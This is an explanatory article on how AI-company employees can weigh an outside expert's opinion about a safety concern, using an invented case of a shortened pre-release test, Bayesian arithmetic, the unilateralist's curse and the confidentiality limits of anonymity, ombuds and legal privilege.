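In July every company scored zero for measuring how well its system works, for having an independent body certify it, and for monitoring retaliation for at least a year after a case closes. Only Google got any points for letting people who report concerns appeal. Some companies may do more than these scores suggest. Anthropic, for example, has publicly promised monitoring and outside reviews but hasn't said what they would cover.

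### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI launched its campaign on Capitol Hill in July 2025 with the backing of more than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International, the National Whistleblower Center and the Future of Life Institute. The campaign asks companies to first publish their full policies, including who can report, who investigates and how the company protects people. It then asks them to publish results, such as the number of reports, how many led to changes, and how many of the people who reported have since left.

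AIWI argues that publishing their whistleblowing policies would do the companies little harm, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. Firms in other industries already do it. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent published statistics about their whistleblowing cases. Staff could also read a published policy without revealing their interest to managers. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on the internal reporting process.

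One company responded by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it in private. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. Anthropic published its partial policy in December, and OpenAI published its longer one in January.

It is hard to tell how much of this the campaign caused. AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, but California's requirement for anonymous internal channels took effect two weeks later. The law did not require Anthropic to publish its policy, but it gave the company a reason to have one ready. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had earlier lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic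 later supported the California law.

The second demand has had less effect. AIWI says Anthropic once gave METR informal information about how staff used its channel, but no leading AI company publishes regular figures. Without them, an employee can read what OpenAI promises to do with a safety concern but can't find out how long the company usually takes or whether a concern has ever delayed a release.

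### What the company can do that an adviser can't

The company's main advantage is that it already has the facts. A compliance officer could ask the training team what changed between the version that got the long test and the final one. The officer could see who approved the shorter schedule and whether the people responsible for the release knew about it. The evaluator could also describe the problem exactly. If the two versions were almost identical, a competent reviewer could settle the evaluator's doubt in an afternoon.

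A concern raised inside the company can also reach people who can delay the release, which no outside adviser can do. But the staff who review safety may not have that power. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. It also found that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's policy does not require a release to wait while the compliance team reviews a concern, so the company could launch the evaluator's model before it finishes reviewing her report.

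Some evidence suggests that internal reporting helps companies. AIWI cites a 2020 study from George Washington University of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines and face fewer major lawsuits. Reports may prevent trouble by alerting managers early, but well-run firms may also be better at encouraging people to speak up. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Fines are also a poor measure of risks that are still legal.

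The insider takes on most of the risk. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others that people who reported internally account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so they would make up most of these cases even if going outside were just as dangerous. Still, the figure shows that using the company's own channel does not keep people safe. One respondent to AIWI's survey of insiders expected subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal, and those would be much harder to prove.

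The company also has an interest in the answer, because a reviewer who finds that three days was too short gives colleagues a reason to miss a launch date. The reviewer may be honest, but the evaluator can't see what they looked at or how carefully. OpenAI's reviewers might tell her only that the right people made the decision with enough information. Even if that's true, she still wouldn't know whether three days was enough. She could ask an outside expert what a developer would need to know about a model before relying on such a short test, and then ask the company whether it knew those things.

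## How far an outside opinion should change one's mind

Any answer the evaluator in the invented case gets will come from an expert who has never seen her company's model and can't check what she wrote. She shouldn't ignore it or treat it as a verdict. How much it should change her mind depends on how worried she was beforehand and how often such experts are right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, combines the two. The probabilities in the worked examples below are invented because nobody has published data on how accurate such advice is.

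### What one answer is worth

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the shortened test missed a serious problem. She asks an expert who says "serious" in 80 percent of serious cases and in 20 percent of cases that are not serious.

Of 100 hypothetical insiders in her position, ten have a serious concern and 90 have a harmless one. The expert recognises eight of the ten serious concerns but also wrongly calls 18 of the harmless ones serious. The expert therefore says "serious" to 26 people and is right about eight of them, or 31 percent. Of the 74 people the expert reassures, two have a serious concern, or about 3 percent.

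The figure is only 31 percent, lower than many people would expect from an expert who is right four times out of five, because harmless concerns outnumber serious ones by nine to one. Even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces many false alarms. If the evaluator had started at 50 percent, the same answer would have raised her estimate to 80 percent.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. The expert is four times as likely to say "serious" when the concern is serious as when it isn't, so that answer multiplies the odds by four. A second expert's agreement multiplies them by four again, as long as their mistakes are independent.

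| What she hears | Odds that the concern is serious | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One expert says "serious" | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One expert says "not serious" | 1 to 36 | 3% |
| Two independent experts say "serious" | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Two independent experts disagree | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One expert says "serious" in reply to a vague question | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| One expert says "not serious" in reply to a vague question | 1 to 13.5 | 7% |

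The last two rows show what she loses by removing the confidential details from her question. In these rows, the expert is assumed to say "serious" in 60 percent of serious cases and 40 percent of the others. She would need four such experts to agree to learn slightly more than she would from one clear answer.

An opinion is also useful only if it could change what she does. If she would escalate at anything above 25 percent, a clear answer could raise her estimate above that, while a vague one would leave it at 14 or 7 percent, too low for her to escalate.

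### How people use advice

Psychologists usually study advice by asking someone to estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities. The person then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. The "weight of advice" is the share of the gap between the two estimates that the person closes. If an evaluator thought a final test needed ten days and an expert said four, she would move to seven days at a weight of 50 percent.

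*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32 percent of the way towards the adviser's when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested good advice. People should meet halfway when two estimates are independent and equally good, so they give their peers too little weight. They move closer to halfway with advisers who sound expert, but a real expert may deserve more than half the weight, and someone who only sounds like one deserves less.

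People also struggle to use advice well when they know exactly how good the adviser is. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. In the first experiment, advice raised their accuracy from 42 to 51 percent, but on average they achieved only 36 percent of the gain possible if they had used the advice as well as they could. The most accurate adviser helped them most, adding 16 percentage points, but the best use of its advice would have added another 12. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's, and participants still made the same kinds of mistakes.

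Judging dots is very different from judging a release, and no one's career depended on the dot judgments. Insiders may also give advice too much weight. Bailey and colleagues note that people who are unsure of their first estimate tend to take more advice, and about half of the respondents to AIWI's survey had little confidence in their ability to judge a risk. By default, AIWI doesn't tell insiders who the experts are, so an insider may defer to them only because they are called experts.

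An easy precaution is for the evaluator to write down, before reading the expert's answer, how likely she thinks it is that her concern is serious, and how much an answer of "serious" or "not serious" would change that estimate. She would then find it harder to dismiss an answer she disliked, or to drop her concern because the expert sounded confident.

### Asking more than one expert

Medicine offers good evidence that a second opinion helps. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,572 teaching cases that doctors and medical students had diagnosed online without consulting one another. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among its top three. Individuals were right 62.5 percent of the time. Merging two people's lists raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and merging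 nine people's lists raised it to 85.6 percent, so more than half of the gain came from the second person.

Pairs of non-specialists also did better than individual specialists on cases in the specialist's own field, by 77.7 percent to 66.3. An insider may therefore gain more from asking two competent generalists than from a long search for the person who knows the subject best. But every teaching case had a known answer and included the important facts, while a stripped-down question about an unreleased model has no known answer and leaves important facts out.

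The gain also depends on the experts making different mistakes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of experts whose errors are correlated is only as informative as a smaller group of independent experts. In the simplest case, where N experts are equally good and every pair's errors have the same correlation r, the group is equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, three experts are equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and adding more experts can't raise that number above two.

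The evaluator's 64 percent assumes that her two experts judge independently. If the second expert only repeats the first one's view, she should stay at 31 percent. If the second copies the first half the time and thinks independently the other half, two answers of "serious" raise her estimate to 40 percent.

Experts can make the same mistake even if they have never spoken to each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) about various threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on the 38 questions with known answers, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. But both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad,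 which the specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Taking the median can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If experts still tend to underestimate new models, several of them could reassure the evaluator for the same bad reason.

Her own question can also lead the experts to make the same mistake. If she writes that the later changes to the model were small, and they weren't, every expert who reads it will start from that false premise.

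Discussion between experts can improve or worsen their judgement. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites earlier research in which people who saw one another's predictions became more alike, which can make the group less accurate. Discussion also doesn't always produce agreement. The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that the specialists and superforecasters would converge on the size of the risks, but the two groups didn't, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. An insider who accepts AIWI's offer of a Delphi round should ask for the original answers as well as the revised ones, because agreement among three experts is stronger evidence if they reached it before seeing one another's answers.

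Insiders may add to the problem by choosing advisers who think as they do. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains that people can use agreement as a sign that an adviser is reliable. This works if the adviser's judgment is independent of theirs, but an adviser who shares their biases will often agree with them and make the same mistakes. Tom, in AIWI's example, would have learned more by naming one person he expected to agree with him and one he didn't.

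A language model could provide a useful extra opinion because its mistakes differ from a person's. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, when a model missed the correct diagnosis altogether, an individual doctor still named it in 30 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the model. The evaluator could ask a model her general question on her own computer the same evening. No one seems to have tested how well models answer questions about release decisions, so she should give the reply little weight, but it might include a consideration her experts missed.

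### When anyone can act alone

The evaluator may not be the only one who knows about the three days of testing. If 20 people know, any one of them can go to a journalist without asking the other 19.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger that arises when each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, all of them want what is best, and each relies on their own judgement. If the step is a mistake, the person who most overestimates its benefits will take it, even if everyone else has judged it correctly. This can happen without anyone being selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

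If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, a single person would wrongly act about 16 percent of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one does is about half.

Suppose the shortened test is harmless and each of the 20 insiders has a 5 percent chance of wrongly going public. The chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If each insider first consults a separate adviser as accurate as the expert in the earlier example, and follows the advice, four in five of these mistakes are stopped. Each insider's chance falls to 1 percent, and the chance that at least one wrongly goes public falls to 18 percent. Real colleagues hear the same rumours and tend to be wrong together, so the group's true chances would probably be lower, but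 advice would still help.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies: people can share their information and reasoning, take into account that others have held back, or leave the decision to a vote or an institution. Consulting an outsider is a modest form of sharing, and it works even if the insiders can't find one another.

Allowing for other people's restraint is difficult. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, explains why, using the example of scientists deciding whether to write a risky paper. Each scientist's decision matters only if none of the others writes it. In that case the others must all think it a bad idea, and a scientist who is no wiser than they are should hold back. But if everybody reasons like this, their silence is no evidence of what they think, and each scientist is back to relying on their own judgement. The post's solution is for each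 scientist who favours publishing to do so only some of the time. With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, and either mistake equally bad, they should each publish about 15 percent of the time when they favour it.

By the post's formulas, this group would still publish a harmful paper 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone followed their first impression. It would also fail to publish a good paper 18 percent of the time. A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time, so pooling what people know works far better than each person being more cautious on their own.

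The evaluator also can't assume that her colleagues' silence means they disagree. They may not know about the three days, or they may be afraid. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers. Social pressure had held back at least 47 percent of these whistleblowers, fear of retaliation at least 43 percent, and doubt that anyone would act at least 40 percent. Famous whistleblowers are not typical, but since all of these eventually spoke up, people who never did may well have felt the same pressures more strongly.

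The unilateralist's curse can affect the company too. If several companies have similar models, the one that is most optimistic about the risks may release first, whatever the others think. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that institutions usually limit the problem. For example, a chemist can send a promising molecule forward for testing even though it may have side effects, because later trials exist to find them. He thought the curse mattered most where society had no such safeguards, and gave future AI as an example. The curse is therefore a reason for caution about launching a model as well as about leaking a concern.

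It applies much less to raising a concern inside the company. Once a journalist publishes, the matter is public, but a board that receives a mistaken warning can still decide to do nothing.

### The opposite mistake

Advice that prevents false alarms will also prevent some true ones. If a model is dangerous and three people have seen the evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of acting on it, at least one will raise the alarm 94 percent of the time. If each consults a separate adviser who wrongly reassures one person in five, the figure falls to 86 percent. If all three rely on the same adviser, it falls to 75 percent, because one wrong answer stops all of them.

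| | No adviser | Separate advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless concern, 20 insiders: chance that someone wrongly goes public | 64% | 18% | 13% |
| Real danger, three witnesses: chance that someone raises the alarm | 94% | 86% | 75% |

An adviser shared by several insiders is slightly better than separate advisers at preventing false alarms, but considerably worse when the danger is real. Few qualified people work outside the companies, so a channel could easily send similar questions to the same two or three experts, and its users would then all be right or wrong together. Assigning different experts to different insiders would lower that risk.

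The best-known objection to the unilateralist's curse concerns these missed alarms. Bostrom and his co-authors raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that a wider electorate, including outsiders, might have supported it, and that people may more easily remember lone actors who turned out to be right than those who did harm. They concede that if other forces already hold people back too much, the curse may have done more good than harm.

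*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post, argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to fit in still strongly discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule in favour of conformity would suppress even more good actions. Its account of these pressures fits most workplaces. In Beri and Baker's sample, employers or others retaliated against at least 57 percent of the whistleblowers.

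The objection is strong against advisers who simply urge caution, because they would add to a pressure that is already too great. It is weaker against advisers who can tell serious concerns from harmless ones. These advisers would also encourage some people to speak up who would otherwise have said nothing, an effect not included in the 86 and 75 percent figures. If advice raised each witness's chance of acting from 48 percent back to 60 percent, someone would be as likely to raise the alarm as without advisers.

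### Advice that only soothes

An insider may feel as relieved by an answer that contains almost no information as by an informative one. An adviser might reassure 95 percent of people with harmless concerns and 80 percent of people with serious ones. If that adviser told the evaluator not to worry, her estimate of the chance that her concern is serious should fall only from 10 percent to about 9. The better expert's reassurance would have lowered it to 3 percent.

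A staff member whose adviser tells her not to worry needs to know how often that adviser tells people they are right to worry. She can't learn that from one conversation, but she can ask what facts would have changed the adviser's answer. If the adviser names some, such as a large amount of training after the last full test, she can check whether they apply to the release. An adviser who can't name any may only be comforting her.

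Even sound reassurance can do harm later. About nine in ten patients urgently investigated for possible cancer turn out not to have it, but *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* reports some evidence that an all-clear can delay diagnosis if new symptoms appear. Similarly, if an expert told the evaluator that short final tests are common, she could pay less attention to the next warning sign. Experts who give an all-clear should also list what would reopen the question.

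People who seek an outside opinion for comfort may still learn something. The review *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* reports that cancer patients often seek second opinions for reassurance, yet up to two-thirds of these opinions lead to changes. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* cites studies in which 2 to 60 percent of patients received a new diagnosis after a second opinion, with a figure of only about 10 percent in general internal medicine. These figures show that second opinions matter, but not how often they are right, because a new diagnosis isn't always a better one.

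### When to stop waiting

Someone who would otherwise stay silent loses nothing by waiting for advice. At 10 percent, the evaluator wouldn't escalate without advice, so a late answer leaves her no worse off than if she had never asked.

Suppose that missing a serious problem is three times as bad as raising a false alarm. An insider should then escalate if she thinks the chance of a serious problem is above 25 percent. If she starts at 40 percent, she should escalate even without advice, so an expert's opinion should change her decision only if it brings her estimate below 25 percent.

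Take 100 people in that position, and count a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed problem as three. If they all escalate immediately, 60 of them raise false alarms, for 60 units of harm. If they all get an expert's answer in time and follow it, they raise 12 false alarms and miss 8 serious problems, for 36 units. If the answer comes too late for any of them to act, they miss all 40 serious problems, for 120 units. Waiting therefore has a higher expected harm than escalating immediately once the chance of a late answer passes about 29 percent. A consultation through AIWI could take weeks, so with a release seven days away, a late answer would be far likelier than that.

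She can mostly avoid this problem by setting a deadline. If she decides on Monday to go to the compliance team on Thursday unless she hears something that changes her mind, she can ask for advice without using it as an excuse to delay.

Most workplace wrongdoing leaves more time for advice than a release decision does. In 80 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, the wrongdoing was a continuing practice rather than a single event, and practices with a known end date typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so spending three weeks on advice would probably have made little difference to most of them. Beri and Baker recommend that a government whistleblower office for AI include a body to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. For release decisions, that body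 would need to answer within days.

### What the evaluator should do with the answer

The most valuable information for the evaluator may be a fact rather than an opinion. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that her company trained the model a good deal further after the last full test. If it did, she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the short test missed something serious. If it didn't, she puts that chance at 1 percent. Her overall estimate is then roughly the 10 percent she started with. A colleague who told her whether the further training took place would move her estimate to either 30 percent or 1 percent, about as far as the expert would, and could do it in an afternoon.

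She should therefore ask the colleague while she waits for the expert. If the changes were small, she can reasonably let the matter rest unless she learns something new. If they were large, 30 percent already exceeds her 25 percent threshold for escalating inside the company, so she needn't wait for an expert to agree.

She would need to be much more confident before going to the press. A wrong public accusation does more damage than a mistaken internal report, and the other people who know about the test could make the same mistake. One expert calling the concern serious wouldn't be enough, because at 31 percent it is still more likely to be harmless. Even the 64 percent from two experts holds only if they reached their views independently and she described the problem correctly. Someone inside the company may be able to tell her within a day whether her description was correct.

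## What keeps a consultation confidential

The more the evaluator in the invented case tells an adviser, the more useful the answer will be, but the more easily her employer can find out that she asked. Four separate protections can keep a consultation private. They fail in different ways, so an insider needs to know which of them an adviser offers.

| Protection | How it works | What defeats it |
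|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The adviser doesn't know who is asking | A detail that only a few people knew, or a mistake on the insider's own computer |
| A promise of secrecy | The adviser agrees not to tell anyone | A leak, a court order, or an exception in the promise |
| Legal privilege | A court can't make the client or the lawyer disclose what they said to each other | Sharing the conversation with others, or asking for something other than legal advice |
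| Never holding the information | The adviser never receives the fact, or has already deleted it | Copies kept elsewhere, and people's memories |

Advisers don't all mean the same thing by "anonymous" and "confidential". GlobaLeaks' *Threat model*, a guide for organisations that run the same submission software as AIWI, calls a user anonymous only if she connects through Tor and hasn't told the recipients who she is. It calls a user with an ordinary browser "confidential", although outsiders might record her internet address.

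### What the software hides

Tor passes a connection through several volunteers' computers and encrypts it in layers, so that no single computer has both the user's internet address and her destination. AIWI's server never receives the evaluator's address, and her internet provider can't see that she visited AIWI. But whoever runs the network she is on may notice that she is using Tor, which would look unusual in an office a week before a launch. AIWI suggests using a public network somewhere she doesn't visit regularly, such as a café.

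Tor also doesn't protect her if her employer monitors the computer itself, because monitoring software can record what she types before Tor encrypts it. That is the reason to use a private machine. AIWI recommends starting it with Tails, an operating system that runs temporarily and leaves almost nothing behind. GlobaLeaks is designed to keep traces out of the browser's history but doesn't guarantee that a forensic examiner would find none.

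GlobaLeaks encrypts each submission on the server with its own keys, and AIWI also encrypts the disks, so someone who stole the server would find it very hard to read the questions. But AIWI's staff have to read them and pass them to experts, and the software can't protect text that someone has copied out of it. GlobaLeaks also doesn't remove hidden data from attached files, because that data can be important evidence in a whistleblowing case. The hidden data may include the writer's name, but an insider with a general question has no reason to attach a file.

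Deletion limits how long a thief or a court could find the question on the server. AIWI deletes it after 21 days without activity, much sooner than GlobaLeaks's default of 90 days. But the 21 days start only after the last activity. Tom's consultation takes just over three weeks, so his question would stay on the server for at least six weeks unless he asked AIWI to remove it sooner.

Software can't remove the risk of being identified on the anonymous call. Even with the camera off, AIWI's staff hear the evaluator's voice, and in such a small field one of them might recognise it. AIWI warns that "100% security is never possible" and that much of the risk lies on the user's side. An insider who starts anonymously can give her name later but can't withdraw it once she has, so it makes sense to start without it.

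### When only five people know

The question can also identify the person who wrote it. GlobaLeaks warns that it can't protect someone who submits data that shows they are its only owner or recently viewed it.

Suppose the evaluator ignored AIWI's rules and asked whether three days of testing was enough when the company had planned ten, and an expert let this slip to someone at her company. Only five people knew about the cut: the launch manager, three engineers and the evaluator. The company could narrow them down as follows:

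| What the company considers | Chance that the evaluator asked |
|---|---|
| Five people knew | 20% |
| The launch manager ordered the cut and would hardly ask an outsider about it | 25% |
| She questioned the schedule in a meeting, which makes her six times as likely to have asked as each engineer | 67% |
| Two of the engineers learned of the cut only after someone had sent the question | 86% |

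The company would have been 86 percent sure who she was without her name, internet address or login code. A manager doesn't need to be certain to quietly take the person they suspect off the project. In about one such case in seven, the manager would punish the wrong person.

Her rewritten question, about which later changes make older test results unreliable, is much safer. If 300 people at several companies could plausibly have asked it, the same sixfold suspicion would imply only a 2 percent chance that she was the one who did. The question also gives no sign that anyone has shortened a test.

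However, even a general question can be traced to her through what she does elsewhere. If she asks a colleague on Tuesday what changed in the final version, and the company hears on Friday that someone asked an outsider a similar question, the colleague may connect the two. GlobaLeaks lists talking to friends and coworkers among the risks it can't protect against. OpenAI learned of Labenz's conversations from a fellow tester he had consulted. The evaluator should ask her colleague as she would ask any ordinary work question, without mentioning an adviser.

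### What a promise can't stop

Once an adviser knows something sensitive, the insider has to rely on the adviser's promise to keep it confidential. If someone at AIWI or one of its experts breaks that promise, the insider can do little about it. To sue, she would normally have to give her name, which her employer might already have by then.

A promise also doesn't bind a court, so if the company sued over a suspected leak, a judge could order AIWI to produce relevant messages and order people to testify about what they remembered. AIWI's founders acknowledged this risk when they launched the service, and offered to talk worried users through what might happen and how likely it was. AIWI keeps its server in Germany, so an American company would probably need a German court's help. That might slow the company down, but an insider shouldn't count on it to stop the request.

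Deleting records protects the insider only if it happens before anyone asks for them. A court can punish people who destroy records after learning that it may want them.

Details are therefore safest when the adviser never receives them. If the evaluator follows AIWI's rules, a court could order AIWI to hand over everything it had, and none of it would show that her company had cut a test short. Withholding such details also protects her from careless experts and thieves, but it makes her question vaguer and the answer less useful.

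Ombuds can't go that far, because they need to hear the facts to help. Instead, they keep no permanent records and regularly destroy their notes. But the International Ombuds Association's *DRAFT Compendium Document* (2026) points out that emails, phone logs and swipe-card records may be outside the ombuds's control. If the evaluator books an appointment from her work account, the company could still have that email after the ombuds has destroyed the notes. The association advises ombuds to use email only for scheduling, if at all, and an insider may not want to use it even for that.

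### The exception for serious harm

An ombuds may break a confidence when there seems to be an imminent risk of serious harm. An AI catastrophe would be serious harm, but it might not be imminent. The evaluator's model is a week from release, and any harm might come months later or never.

The standards also don't state how likely the harm has to be. If ombuds multiplied the size of a harm by its probability, almost any doubt about a powerful model would justify breaking confidentiality. A one in 100,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to ten deaths on average. The evaluator's 10 percent chance that the test missed something serious could easily be enough. The promise of confidentiality would then not protect the people with the gravest concerns, and they would soon stop seeking advice.

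Ombuds seem to interpret the exception much more narrowly. Hedeen and Rowe write in *Working Definition of an Organizational Ombuds* (2026) that visitors choose what to do except in "very rare cases". The International Ombuds Association's 2009 standards, reproduced in its *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022), let an ombuds use the exception only if there was also "no other reasonable option". The association's summary of the current exception in *An Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* (2023) omits that condition, but the exception in the charter for its own ombuds, *IOA Ombuds Charter* (2022), covers only serious physical harm.

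An adviser to AI staff could combine the strictest parts of these texts and break a confidence only to prevent imminent, serious physical harm that nothing else would prevent. An insider's report that a user was getting working instructions for an attack this weekend would meet that test, but the evaluator's case would not. This rule would keep the promise of confidentiality meaningful, but the adviser would have to stay silent about a model that might do enormous harm in a year, even if nobody could undo the release.

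Lawyers work under a similar rule. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. A 10 percent chance of a missed problem falls well short of that standard. AIWI's promise to act only with the insider's consent has no exception for serious harm.

Butensky (2011), in *Imminent Risk — A Serious Exception to Confidentiality*, recommends that ombuds decide in advance how to handle cases of imminent risk and notes that many of these cases offer alternatives to breaking a confidence. For example, an ombuds might ask the people approving a release to confirm how long the final version had been in testing, without saying why. That would work well in a large department, but if only five people know that testing was cut short, the question could expose the evaluator who raised the concern almost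 as surely as giving her name.

The exception could even be used against her, because corporations may count a threat to sensitive proprietary information as an "imminent risk", according to the association's overview. At an AI company with such a rule, an ombuds might feel obliged to report an evaluator who said she was thinking of showing test results to an outside expert. She should ask to see the office's written charter before she mentions any such plan.

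According to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026), the June 2026 draft of the standards also allows ombuds to disclose information with the visitor's permission, to defend themselves against misconduct charges, or when the law requires it. The draft is the first to list legal requirements as a separate exception.

### Privilege, and experts who work for a lawyer

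Legal privilege gives an insider protection in court that a private promise of confidentiality can't. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a client can refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer and can prevent others from disclosing them. The Tax Adviser (2013) gives three conditions: the communication must be between client and lawyer, made in confidence, and made to get legal advice.

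Privilege covers the evaluator's conversation with her lawyer but not the facts they discussed. If the company's lawyers asked her under oath how long the test had lasted, she couldn't refuse to answer on the ground that she had told her own lawyer. The lawyer she consults has to be her own because the company's lawyers act for the company, which controls the privilege over what she tells them and can use what she said against her.

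A third person in the room normally ends the protection, because courts presume that the conversation was not confidential. This is a problem for someone whose lawyer doesn't understand AI and needs an expert's help. The usual solution comes from a tax case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Kovel* (1961).

Louis Kovel was a former tax agent with accounting skills who worked for a law firm. A grand jury was investigating one of the firm's clients, and Kovel refused to answer questions about what the client had told him. A judge decided that privilege never extended beyond lawyers and sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a lawyer who doesn't speak a client's language can use an interpreter without losing the privilege, and that a lawyer may need the same sort of help with a technical subject. It set aside the sentence and sent the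 case back because nobody had established whether Kovel had been helping in this way.

The court also limited the rule so that lawyers can't extend privilege to accountants or scientists merely by putting them on the payroll. The client must be seeking the lawyer's legal advice. Golding Lawyers' *Kovel Letter Attorney Client Privilege Risk in IRS Voluntary Disclosure* quotes the court as saying that there is no privilege "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's".

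This is awkward for third opinions, because an insider usually wants the expert's advice. If the evaluator hires a lawyer only so an expert can tell her whether three days is enough, a court may well find that the conversation was not privileged. Privilege would be more likely to apply if she asked the lawyer whether the law would protect her if she reported the test. The answer may depend on whether she could reasonably believe the release was dangerous, and the lawyer can't judge that without someone to explain the test records. She would hear much the same technical explanation, but as part of legal advice.

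Lawyers usually put the expert's role in writing, which helps, but judges look at what the expert actually did. Courts have also differed over how far to extend the *Kovel* rule. The lawyer should therefore hire the expert before the insider shares any details, and give the expert specific questions to answer.

### Why a court refused to protect an ombuds

Many ombuds would like a privilege of their own. The best-known American ruling against one is the Eighth Circuit's *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1997). The aircraft maker laid off Frank Carman, a manager, in 1992, and he sued for age discrimination. When he asked for notes held by a company ombuds, the company refused, citing the ombuds's promise of confidentiality. The trial judge sided with the company, but the appeals court reversed.

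The court said it would create a new privilege only if the public benefit outweighed the loss of relevant evidence. It agreed that settling disputes without lawsuits was worthwhile, but found that the company had not shown that ombuds did this better than other methods. The company also had not shown that ombuds would lose most of their value without a privilege, since they could still promise not to tell management. The judges thought employees worried far more about an ombuds who sided with the company than about a lawsuit years later, and that a privilege would not ease the greater worry.

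This reasoning fits the evaluator quite well, whose immediate fear is that her manager will find out this week. But the judges also assumed that an employee with a good complaint would have nothing to hide from a court. That assumption is less convincing for an AI insider, who may have revealed company secrets while explaining her concern and could be sued for it.

The case also shows that an employee may be the one who wants the notes. Carman wanted evidence for his claim, and his employer tried to withhold it by citing confidentiality. An insider who later says the company punished her for raising a concern could be in the same position.

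The International Ombuds Association argues that McDonnell Douglas defended the privilege half-heartedly, for a programme it had already closed, and that other courts have protected well-designed ombuds offices. One had done so for the same company in 1991. The appeals court criticised the lack of evidence, so an ombuds office that presented stronger evidence might succeed. But the association no longer tells its members to claim a privilege. It explains in its comparison table that no jurisdiction supported the old wording, which could have forced ombuds to choose between breaking their standards and making a spurious argument in court. The law is also uncertain in California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters. A court there recognised a limited protection in 1995, but a 2017 ruling left it to whoever claims confidentiality to justify it.

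New state laws could change this. In February 2026, the American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* urged all states to adopt a model law that would prevent anyone from compelling an ombuds to disclose confidential information, with a few exceptions such as an imminent risk of serious harm. The model law takes effect only in states that adopt it. Even there, federal courts apply their own privilege rules to claims under federal law, such as Carman's age discrimination claim.

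### Experts first or a lawyer first

AIWI starts with experts, which suits an insider like Tom because he can ask his question in general terms. He doesn't need to find a lawyer or treat his doubt as a legal dispute, and the question reveals very little if someone else obtains it.

The evaluator, by contrast, can't ask a useful question without giving details that identify her. If she started with a lawyer, she could explain everything to someone whom a court can't normally force to repeat it, though her contract may not allow this. Finding a lawyer also takes time, and legal privilege protects the conversation only to the extent that she is seeking legal advice.

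She can combine the two, but if she consults an expert through AIWI and her lawyer later hires the same expert, the earlier exchange doesn't become privileged. AIWI also offers Third Opinion to lawyers, so her lawyer could submit a general question for her. But the expert would be answering under AIWI's terms, and a court might not see that as helping the lawyer in the way *Kovel* requires. For anything confidential, the lawyer should hire the expert directly.

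With a week left, she would do best to give the full facts only to a lawyer and to send AIWI nothing she would mind her employer reading. The table shows the US rules, which vary by state.

| Adviser | What they can hear | What a court can compel | When they may break confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
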